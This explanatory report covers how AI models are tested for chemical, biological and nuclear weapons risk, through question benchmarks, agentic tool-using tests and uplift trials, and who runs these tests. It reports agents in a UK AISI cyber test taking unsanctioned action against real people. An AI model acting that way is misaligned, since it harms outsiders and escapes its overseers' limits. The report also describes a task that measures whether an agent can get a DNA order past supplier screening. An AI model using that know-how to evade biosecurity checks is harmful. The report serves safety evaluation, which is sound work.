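# Testing AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: question tests, tool-using tests and who should run them

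## What these tests are meant to establish

Companies that develop large AI models test whether they can help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Government institutes and outside specialists run similar tests, often on the same models before release. The models are mostly language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have concentrated on biology, partly because a virus can spread far beyond the place of an attack, a reason given in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

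The tests come in two broad kinds. In a *static question test*, the model answers a fixed set of questions, one reply to each, without tools, and a marker compares the replies with a key or scoring guide. In an *agentic evaluation*, the model gets a task, software tools and an environment to act in. It works through many steps, and the evaluators score what it produces or the state it leaves the computer in. The difference is like that between a driving-theory exam and a practical driving test. In announcing its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, recalled that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its first safety policy in September 2023. Models can now browse the web, write and run code, and take long series of actions on their own, so a static question test leaves out much of what they do.

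### The decision a test serves

Somebody has to decide whether a new model can go out as it is, whether it needs stronger safeguards first, or whether only vetted customers should have it. Developers prepare for that decision by fixing thresholds in advance. A threshold, in the account of Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), marks the point at which a model's potential risks warrant deeper inspection and sometimes heavier safeguards. (The Forum is an association of leading AI developers.)

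Most thresholds for biology are based on what a model can do, although the underlying concern is harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains why. A threshold based on the likelihood and size of harm would be the most direct, but the estimates are too uncertain to apply reliably. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability is a compromise because it is more closely tied to harm than computing power is, and easier to measure than harm itself.

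OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the higher one needs them during development. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising this framework.

Developers can also restrict a model to approved users. OpenAI did this on 30 October 2026 when it launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, only for organisations that it approves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), each applicant must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over access. If testers underestimate a model's risks, the public gets it without the safeguards it needs, and if they overestimate them, biologists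 face unnecessary refusals and access checks.

### The novice and the expert

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and with what help from the AI. Two are commonly used. In the novice case, the AI helps someone with little relevant training make a known kind of weapon. In the expert case, it helps a skilled and well-funded team make a new kind. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes these cases as lowering barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm.

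Developers agree fairly closely on the novice case. Frontier Model Forum found a version of it in all six company frameworks it compared in 2025. The expert case has changed more. Anthropic's change log (2026) shows that the company added an expert threshold in March 2025, for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and revised it in May 2026. The threshold in Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps hundreds.

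These cases call for different tests because the people in them lack different things. A novice lacks know-how that many trained people already have. Testers can therefore write questions with known answers, including some about what to do when a procedure fails, and compare the model's scores with those of working scientists. They can also run an experiment with non-specialists, giving the model to half of them.

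That experiment measures *uplift*, the improvement a person gains from the model over what they could do with other resources, such as the internet. If 40% of beginners with a search engine bake an acceptable loaf, and 55% of beginners with a search engine and a chatbot do, the chatbot's uplift is 15 percentage points. A model can recite the recipe perfectly and still provide no uplift if the recipe is on the first page of search results. If the "other resources" include last year's AI models, each new model may seem to add little while the total help available keeps growing, so some developers compare against the resources of a fixed past year.

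Little of this carries over to the expert case. There is no answer key for something nobody has made, and a randomised trial with a few hundred scarce specialists is hardly practical. Testers instead have to give the model research tasks, such as a safe design problem with a measurable result. They also have to try harder to get its best performance, which is called *elicitation*. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, argues that limited elicitation may be enough when attackers are unsophisticated, but that testers need to search thoroughly for the best prompts and enhancements when attackers are sophisticated.

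Using question tests to cover novices and tool tests to cover experts no longer works. Biological design tools, which are software that predicts or designs biological molecules, have so far been hard for outsiders to operate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in one tool's database and could do little with the results. A language model that selects such a tool, prepares its inputs and explains its outputs removes some of that difficulty, particularly for novices. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) still treated language models and biological tools as separate threats. The Forum's 2026 brief recommends testing them in combination, which seems right because language models can now operate biological tools.

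### Four changes inside the word "agentic"

A harmless example of laboratory planning is a school experiment testing whether cress seedlings grow taller under red, blue or white light. The school has two shelves, one warmer than the other.

When the problem is set as a multiple-choice question, the model chooses one of four lettered layouts and is marked on its choice. The correct layout puts every colour on both shelves, so that an effect of warmth cannot be mistaken for an effect of light.

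In the tool-using version of the problem, the model gets a folder containing a week of temperature readings, a price list, a budget and a calendar of the days when the room is open. It can read the files and run code, and it must produce a layout, a watering schedule and an order list. A program then checks whether every colour is on both shelves, nobody has to water on a closed day, the order fits the budget, and there are enough pots to detect a difference of one centimetre. If the model simulates the experiment halfway through the task and finds that it has too few pots, it can change the plan.

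| | As a question | As a task with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | File access, a calendar, code |
| Attempts | One reply | Many drafts, with error messages and trial runs in between |
| Object of the score | A chosen letter | The finished plan |
| Computing budget | One short reply | Perhaps an hour of work |

Tools are only one of the four changes that people tend to describe as "giving the model tools", and the four do not all move the score in the same direction. Repeated attempts raise it. A model that finds a sound layout 30% of the time, given five independent tries and a reliable check on each, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Scoring a whole product lowers it, because every part has to be right. If a plan depends on ten separate things, a model that would score 95% on them as separate questions gets the whole plan right with probability 0.95¹⁰,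 or about 60%, even though its knowledge is the same.

A gap between a question score and a task score can therefore have several explanations. To attribute the gap to the tools, a tester must keep the number of attempts, the scoring method and the computing budget the same. Even a small mistake can distort a comparison. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on a biology test by SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risk, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that web search was switched on in the original run but not in the runs of the comparison models. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) states that a result applies to a particular system tested under a particular procedure. That system includes the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. Lowering the same model's reasoning effort from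 "max" to "high" can also change the score.

The task version tests execution. In its 2024 taxonomy of biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum separated knowing how to do a step from being able to carry it out independently. The cress plan tests whether a model can do the planning independently, but not whether it can grow the cress.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Having a model help build a weapon to find out whether it can would be irresponsible, so evaluators use a *proxy task*, a safer task that needs the same skill. The cress plan, for example, could serve as a proxy for skill in designing experiments. Evaluators hope to use the result either to *rule out* a dangerous capability, concluding that it is absent, or to *rule it in*, concluding that it is present.

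*Declare and Justify* (2024) states that a proxy task can rule out a dangerous capability only if success at the proxy is *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. For example, someone who cannot play a scale on the piano cannot play a concerto. To show that the capability is present, success at the proxy must be *sufficient*, or nearly so, for success at the dangerous task. Playing a scale well does not show that someone can play a concerto, but playing several hard passages at full speed would be good evidence. Few tasks meet both conditions, so easy proxies are better for ruling a capability out and hard ones are better for showing that it is present.

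It is hard to show that a model must be able to pass a question test to be dangerous. A model without tools may fail a question because it does not remember a fact that it could look up with a search engine. In that case, the failure rules out very little about what the model could do as people will actually use it. *Declare and Justify* raises the broader concern that an AI system acting autonomously might reach a dangerous result by a route no human would take, without needing the ability being tested.

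NTI accepts low performance as evidence that a system lacks a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators adequately elicited it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

*Safety Cases* (2024) treats ruling in a dangerous capability as easier than ruling one out, since a developer can simply show the model succeeding at a range of proxy tasks. Success does show that the model has the skill those tasks share, but a further argument is needed to conclude that it could help someone make a weapon, because that also takes physical work the tasks leave out.

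Developers make many decisions without having ruled a dangerous capability either in or out. For example, Anthropic said it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" meaningful help to people with a basic scientific education. OpenAI applied safeguards to *ChatGPT agent*, a product that can operate a computer, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

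### Capability, propensity and risk

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone gets the best out of it. *Propensity* is what it will do in practice, including which requests it refuses. The two are easy to confuse because a refusal and a wrong answer can both score zero.

A low score can reflect refusals as well as a lack of knowledge, as a comparison of GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra shows. The two models have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and differ only in the limits on what they answer and who may use them. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra 29.2%. With refusals counted as failures, Rosalind scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. Someone who saw only Astra's score could have mistaken the effect of its extra refusals, 15 percentage points, for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI therefore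 also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which is 85.0% for Rosalind. This score is deliberately generous, since the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong.

For the same reason, developers often measure capability before they add safeguards, or with the safeguards removed. Whether the safeguards work needs a separate test. A model that refuses every dangerous request in that test may still have the ability, and a user who gets past the refusals would have access to it.

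*Risk* also depends on the world outside the model. Expected harm is roughly the number of people who try, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage a success would do. A test for the novice case mainly helps estimate the chance of success, and a test for the expert case also helps estimate the damage. Neither measures how many people would try. Transformer's article points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare.

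Peppin and colleagues also object that information is only an early step, since an attacker still needs materials, practical skill and a laboratory. They concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now dated, because the trials they reviewed involved models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and Anthropic later reported that people with Claude 4 models drafted far better plans than people with only the internet. Their point about the other steps holds up much better, because the later participants were also only writing plans. As NTI states, no capability test, safeguard test or uplift study directly measures biological risk. Inferring risk from a score requires a specified attacker and route, and evidence that the model removes an obstacle on that route or makes the outcome worse.

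### Who runs the tests, and what they can publish

An *information hazard* is knowledge whose publication could help someone cause harm. Test questions, answer keys and lists of what a model got right can all be hazardous, so testers tend to publish totals and hold back details, much as a museum might announce that it is improving its alarms without printing a map of the gaps. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of disclosure to balance openness against this danger. However, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI complains that outsiders often cannot tell what a test measures, and doubts that information hazards fully explain the lack of detail.

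Developers do much of the testing, since they have the model first and can switch off its safeguards. General evaluators test AI systems for many kinds of risk. They include METR, a non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Domain specialists know the hazard itself. SecureBio, for example, writes and runs biology tests, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific worked on several of the early uplift studies. Governments contribute intelligence that no company has about who might attempt an attack, and they control the classified knowledge that a realistic test of nuclear risk would need.

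## Building and reading a question test

Writing a question test for weapons risk is much like writing any other exam. Somebody has to choose the topics, draft and check the questions, and find out how well people do. Weapons risk is harder to test because the most relevant questions are often too dangerous to publish, and many of the safe ones cover facts that anyone can look up.

Four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) show the main choices. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) and LAB-Bench, both from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) followed in 2025 and is still in use. The firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group presented the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) in December 2025.

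| | Answer format | Size | Question writers | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | One correct option out of four | 4,157 questions | Academics and technical consultants | From other researchers, in 2025 |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice | Eight sets of questions | FutureHouse, a research organisation | Human scores on the same questions |
| VCT | Every correct statement in a list | 322 questions, many with images | Virologists | Experts average 22.1% |
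| B3 | Open-ended, with experts rating the replies | 1,010 prompts | Experts and non-experts | None; the comparison is with ordinary search tools |

### From a threat model to a set of questions

For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) divided weapon-making into stages and worked out what someone would need to know at each. They avoided the most dangerous knowledge itself and wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. A safe-cracking test built this way might include questions on how combination locks work, how locksmiths open car doors and which drill bits cut hardened steel. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The set covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000. The public release seems to be smaller than the paper's total, since the counts in *ICCU*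 (2026) add up to 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argued that a long list of separate questions loses the links between them, so they built B3 as a tree. Ten biosecurity experts helped divide a bacterial attack into 9 categories of activity, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 queries, which are questions an attacker might ask while attempting one of those tasks. The team included non-experts because someone with a doctorate in microbiology is a poor judge of what a beginner would ask.

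The tree changes how to interpret a score. Suppose a baking test has ten questions on each of ten loaves. One model correctly answers four questions about every loaf, while another correctly answers all ten questions about four loaves and none about the rest. Both score 40%, but only the second can guide someone through a whole recipe. Ackerman and colleagues similarly argue that a model that gets three-quarters of a weapons test wrong may still be dangerous if the quarter it gets right covers one complete task. A flat list can also exaggerate progress, because if twenty questions depend on one skill, a model that acquires that skill gains twenty marks at once.

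The writers then cut questions that are too dangerous to publish and questions that a search engine would answer. For WMDP, experts flagged sensitive questions, two more experts rechecked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against American export controls. For B3, the researchers dropped queries that people could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361 queries.

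These two cuts conflict. A fact is usually safe to print because it is already easy to find, so an attacker hardly needs a model to get it. This is a serious problem for WMDP. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low-skilled person could find some of its material in routine online sources, and Epoch AI thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz. VCT aims to test practical knowledge that virologists use in the laboratory and that searches do not turn up.

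One solution is to keep the questions private, as SecureBio has done with three newer tests that *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes as non-public. B3 has no answer key, so someone who obtained its prompts would not get the answers with them. Its creators also restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users.

### Baselines and holdouts

A model's score means little until people have taken the same test. SecureBio had virologists answer VCT questions in their own sub-fields, with internet access, and they averaged 22.1%. Strict marking helps explain the low average. In the current version, each question lists four to ten statements, and a reply earns credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets a seven-statement question right about 21% of the time (0.8⁷).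 By the same arithmetic, a model that scores 52% judges each statement correctly about 91% of the time. The model is well ahead of the experts, but by less than the ratio of their scores suggests.

A *private holdout* is a set of questions that the test's creators never publish. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive and kept them as a private holdout. Each of the two models they tried was about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more hazardous ones, although both models were small by today's standards.

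Holdouts also help to detect *contamination*, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. A model that would otherwise score 60% will score 68% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, but it will still score 60% on private questions of the same difficulty. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so its questions may be in the training data of any model trained since then.

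### What the marks mean

On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the answers right. If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score *p* is

p = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (4p − 1)/3.

A score of 60% therefore implies that the model knows about 47% of the answers. The correction matters most near the bottom of the scale. Li and colleagues used WMDP to test *unlearning*, training a model to lose particular knowledge. Their method cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, which after correction is a fall from 54% to about 6%. The uncorrected scores would suggest that nearly half the knowledge survived.

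The formula assumes that models guess at random, which they rarely do. The options can contain cues, such as an absurd answer or a correct one that is noticeably more careful than the others. If a model can always eliminate two of four options, a score of 60% implies that it can answer only 20% of the questions without guessing. Confident mistakes bias the estimate downward, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer has no chance of a lucky guess.

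Blind guessing rarely works in VCT's format. A question with four statements has 15 possible selections, not counting an empty one, and a question with ten has 1,023, so a guess succeeds about 7% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Epoch AI notes that this format was harder for models than either ordinary multiple choice or open-ended answers.

LAB-Bench's successor shows how much an easier format can raise a model's score. LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions to test practical biology skills such as reading figures, finding faults in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) has more than 1,900 new or revised tasks, mostly without answer options and in more realistic settings. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original. The missing options cannot explain the whole drop, because the new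 tasks are also harder in other ways. For example, some versions supply a whole paper instead of just the relevant figure.

B3 does not use automatic marking. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes its trial run, in which 15 experts rated 942 replies from one unnamed model for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and how likely an ordinary user would be to accept the reply. The last rating is a good idea because a beginner who believes a wrong answer will waste months of work, and one who distrusts a right answer may get no help from it. It is also the least reliable of the five, since the experts had to imagine how somebody much less expert would react. Each expert had roughly 200 to 400 replies to read, which is a lot of specialist time for one model.

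### Current scores and saturation

A test is *saturated* when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. WMDP's biology section is saturated. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and gpt-oss-120b 86.3%, each with a margin of error of nearly two points, though neither is among the strongest models of 2026. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that several models match or exceed experts on the same section. Laurent and colleagues describe parts of LAB-Bench as nearly saturated too, with models above human level on its cloning questions, though its database questions remain difficult.

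VCT has stayed difficult for longer. In June 2025 the best score was 43.8%, from OpenAI's o3. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* reports 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview reached 57.4%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio has since revised the test, and the July 2026 release has 279 questions, so older and newer scores are only roughly comparable.

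The widest recent comparison covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested 13 of them, including its own Beam, on the part of VCT that needs no images and on SecureBio's three non-public tests. Two of those tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), use the same strict marking as VCT. The third, World-Class Biology (WCB), requires written answers to problems that need rare expertise.

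| Test | Questions | Human reference | Best of 13 open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| WCB | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The human reference for VCT is the experts' own accuracy. For the other tests, it is instead a score that SecureBio reports as higher than the experts' median (HPCT and MBCT) or mean (WCB).

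None of the four tests is saturated, since even the best scores leave plenty of room for improvement. But even the weakest of the 13 models beat the human reference on HPCT, with 48.3%, and on MBCT, with 43.2%. A test can still rank models long after its scores have stopped giving anyone a reason to call a model safe. People do confuse beating the experts with saturating the test. Epoch AI pointed out that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 had called VCT saturated merely because the model had beaten the expert baseline.

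The rankings may also be unreliable. Beam came first on HPCT, but five models finished within one percentage point of each other on 100 questions. If those questions are a sample of the ones SecureBio might have asked, a score of 60% has a margin of error of nearly ten points. Good questions from specialists are expensive, so the most relevant tests tend to be short, which makes their scores less precise, and tests with enough questions to give precise scores tend to be easy.

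### What question tests do well, and how they mislead

Question tests take little work to run once somebody has written them. Reflection AI put 13 models through all four tests three times each, collecting nearly 20,000 answers. A program marked the answers on three of the tests, and a panel of other language models marked the fourth. Anyone with the same questions can repeat the tests on a newer model and compare the results. Epoch AI considered question tests the only kind of biological evaluation that outsiders could easily compare across companies and over time.

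A model is also unlikely to fail a question test for technical reasons, because it has no software to install or web pages to load. Technical failures can still happen, though. Reflection AI's instructions told models to answer in a template that contained a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign into their replies, and the marking program treated their clear answers as missing until the company corrected for it. An evaluator who had not looked at the raw replies would have concluded that those models knew less virology than they did.

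Refusals distort scores more. In one round of tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some sets but scored highly on those they answered. Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers on VCT, HPCT and MBCT and did not report them separately, so its figures may understate some models' knowledge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also tested a version without trained refusals.

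Answering questions about laboratory work is also different from doing it. Each protocol question in LAB-Bench presents a published procedure with an error added, and the model must explain why the experiment failed. Epoch AI doubted that these invented errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and noted that an attacker could look up the correct version. Even a realistic question is normally about one problem that the examiner has already isolated. In practice somebody has to notice that there is a problem, which a list of candidate statements already reveals.

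### Whether a low score is reassuring

Li and colleagues treated the knowledge sampled by WMDP as necessary but not sufficient for helping someone make a weapon. On this view, a low score is reassuring, but a model with a high score might still be unable to combine its facts into a workable series of steps. Epoch AI later applied the same reasoning to biological question tests generally.

A Reflection AI study supports the caution about high scores. Beam and Kimi K3 both score at least 50% on VCT's text questions, more than double the experts' accuracy. Reflection AI asked twenty people without a scientific education to write plans for making a biological weapon, ten with access to Beam and ten with access to Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero.

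A trial with 20 people is too small to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. One of the ten Kimi K3 users scored 56, and a result of one in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Some of the zeros may also reflect refusals, since Beam refused about 65% of high-risk requests in a separate test. The trial does show that a model can beat virologists on a virology test while most of the beginners who use it make little or no progress. ("Checking test scores against people and laboratory work" covers larger studies, including one in which novices used models on virology questions.)

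Low scores are less reassuring than they look. Whether a score is low depends on the test's format and on who might use the model. A score of 29% on WMDP is close to chance, but 22% on VCT is the level of a specialist, and a model that scores 12% there might still know far more than the beginner asking it for help. As in the baking example, a poor average can also hide complete knowledge of one task. A model with a search engine may also be able to look up information it doesn't have, which is covered in "Measuring what tool access adds to a question test".

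A low score can help rule out a risk if it is close to what guessing would give, the testers have removed refusals, and the model does badly on every task in the threat model. Small models and models that have been through unlearning may meet those conditions. The leading models do not, so their scores on these tests cannot rule out any risk.

### Epoch AI's critique and what followed

In June 2025 Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Question tests made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most widely used were WMDP, LAB-Bench and VCT, and the first two were already largely saturated.

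Epoch AI also complained that most of the other evaluations lacked detail. For one trial, for instance, Anthropic set a danger threshold at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no evidence of running biological evaluations. Epoch AI added that the tests barely addressed the main reasons for scepticism about AI-assisted attacks, which are the need for hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. It still thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4.

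Some of this has improved. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by TakeOverBench, describes VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Mueller and Donoughe, who run SecureBio's AI work, report that the organisation now licenses its tests to several developers and that xAI is among the companies citing them. Outsiders have also begun to check companies' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against the STREAM framework. Reflection AI now publishes its scoring rule, the number of runs, the human references and each participant's mark in its trial, far more than most companies disclosed in 2025. It also says it has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

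Developers still rely on question tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes VCT among the evaluations for one of its weapons thresholds. Mueller and Donoughe, whose organisation wrote the test, say it is still unclear how scores on such benchmarks translate into changes in real-world risk.

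## Building and running a test with tools

To build an agentic evaluation, testers choose a task, set up a computer on which a model can do it safely, and write a program to score the result. They then run the test repeatedly and read through what the model did. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented example, the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark. SecureBio built it with another organisation, Active Site. OpenAI and Anthropic were already citing its tasks in their model reports in 2025.

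### Choosing a step

Few of the steps in making a biological weapon suit a test. The step should be one that stops people today and that a model might make easier. A computer must also be able to check the result without anyone making anything dangerous. One obvious candidate is operating biological software. RAND, an American research organisation, says AI agents may erode this barrier.

ABC-Bench is about obtaining DNA. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers, which make it in pieces of limited length and check orders for dangerous sequences. In the fragment task, the agent designs pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join. The screening task tests whether an agent can get an order past the suppliers' checks. Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt for this task for safety reasons. In the robot task, the agent programs a machine that measures and mixes liquids.

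By the standard of *Declare and Justify*, a model that fails these tasks could still be dangerous. It might be unable to program the robot but still help someone who mixes liquids by hand. Passing the tasks would show only that a model removes particular obstacles.

Liu and colleagues set out seven principles for tests like theirs. A test should measure abilities that could help an attacker while giving away as little as possible, and it should test models as agents, with the tools they would normally have. Its tasks should cover a range of skills and correspond to steps on one route to harm, so that the results together suggest how far along that route a model could get. Scoring should be objective, repeatable and fast enough to keep up with new models. The test also needs a human baseline, with a precise account of who took part.

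The two principles about scoring push test designers towards coding tasks, because the easiest output to score automatically is a file that a program could have produced. An agent can do all three ABC-Bench tasks largely by writing code, which Liu and colleagues consider the most important limitation of the test's coverage. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier biosecurity tests with tools often limited the tools to stages peripheral to the harmful aim.

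### The environment, the tools and the budget

The agent usually works in a *container*, an isolated part of a computer with its own files and programs. For the cress experiment, the container would hold the temperature readings, the price list and the calendar, but not the program that checks the plan.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for a sound test. *Task validity* means that a model can succeed if and only if it has the skill being tested. A test lacks task validity if a missing file makes a capable model fail or a stray answer key lets an incapable one pass. *Outcome validity* means that the score correctly reflects whether the model succeeded.

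Liu and colleagues ran into the missing-file problem when agents working on the robot task could not retrieve the manual for a laboratory kit, which they regularly looked up, through their web tool. The human experts could read the manual online, so the team put a copy in the agents' environment. Otherwise, the team might have mistaken a fault in the web tool for a gap in the models' knowledge of biology.

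To keep agents from finding the answers, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), a study of biology agents, gave one agent a private temporary folder and turned off web search for another. It also checked every transcript, the full record of a run, for attempts to open other runs' folders or the answer-key files. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) did pilot runs first and closed the shortcuts they exposed.

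Isolating a test also protects people outside it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on cyberattack tasks, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the technical report's count of 19 such instances across 122 attempts. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. An agent in a biology test under the same conditions could contact a real supplier.

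A real attacker has the internet, so a test without it is less realistic. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) decides case by case how much access to allow. It runs coding tests fully offline, but in cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. ABC-Bench provides web search for two of its three tasks. In weapons tests, a saved copy of the relevant public literature would let the agent read much of what an attacker could, but not contact anybody.

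A test can be too easy if its designers do too much of the setup in advance. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) describes another SecureBio test, which measures how well agents use protein-design software on a problem with both medical and harmful applications. The test environment came with the software already installed. Setting up that software takes expertise and computing resources, so a novice using a model that does well in ABLE could still fail to get the software running.

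Liu and colleagues also tried several versions of each prompt to get the best performance from the models. They left out biological information that a non-expert could not easily find. This is a sensible rule for testing how much a model would help a novice, because if the prompt supplies the expertise, the score is a poor measure of what the model would contribute.

Then there is the budget. Liu and colleagues gave human experts up to five hours per task and ran each model at the highest reasoning setting its provider supported. The right limit depends on the threat model, since a novice may have a monthly subscription and a state programme may have a data centre. It helps to run a test at two or three budgets. If the score is still climbing at the largest one, the tester has found the limit of the budget and not yet the limit of the model. ("Turning test results into a risk decision" covers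 a dispute over the computing budget used to test Claude Mythos 5.1.)

### Scoring the product

Liu and colleagues prefer to have a program mark the test, then a language model whose marking people have checked, and human experts only as a last resort. All three ABC-Bench tasks use a program, which awards part of the mark for each criterion the product meets, giving a score from 0 to 1.

Partial credit gives testers more information than a pass or a fail, but it is easy to misread. If the program that checks the cress plan gives a quarter of a mark for each of its four checks, a plan that gets only the number of pots wrong scores 0.75, even though the school would learn nothing from the experiment. A model that produces a perfect plan three times out of four could also average 0.75, but it would be much more useful.

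ABLE reports both average scores and rates of complete success, and the two can rank models differently. On the task of running the design software, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.86 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.76, but Claude Sonnet 4 produced a perfect answer in four runs out of ten and Gemini 3 Pro in five. The rate of complete success is usually more relevant to a threshold about whether a model can get someone past an obstacle. The main results of ABC-Bench, however, are averages with partial credit.

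### Models against experts

For the human baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. The biologists were paid $200 per task and could not use AI. They spent 175 hours in total. Eight models then attempted each task ten times.

| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores | Refusals |
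|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 0.33 (12 experts) | 0.70 to 1.00 | Three models refused at least half the samples |
| Screening | 0.22 (13 experts) | 0.39 to 0.78, from four models | Three models refused every sample and one refused 90% |
| Robot | 0.20 (9 experts) | 0.51 to 1.00 | One model refused 10% |

Every model Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert on each task for which it had a score. They conclude that every model did so on all three tasks, which is a slight overstatement because some models refused the whole screening task and have no score on it. The models' lead was large, but smallest on the screening task, which has no published procedure to follow.

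Hardly any of the twelve experts scored near the "expert level" of 0.33 on the fragment task, which is their mean score. The percentiles that Liu and colleagues report imply that five experts scored around 0.75 or higher. For the mean to be 0.33, the other seven must have scored close to zero. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, more than twice the expert mean, but outperformed only those seven.

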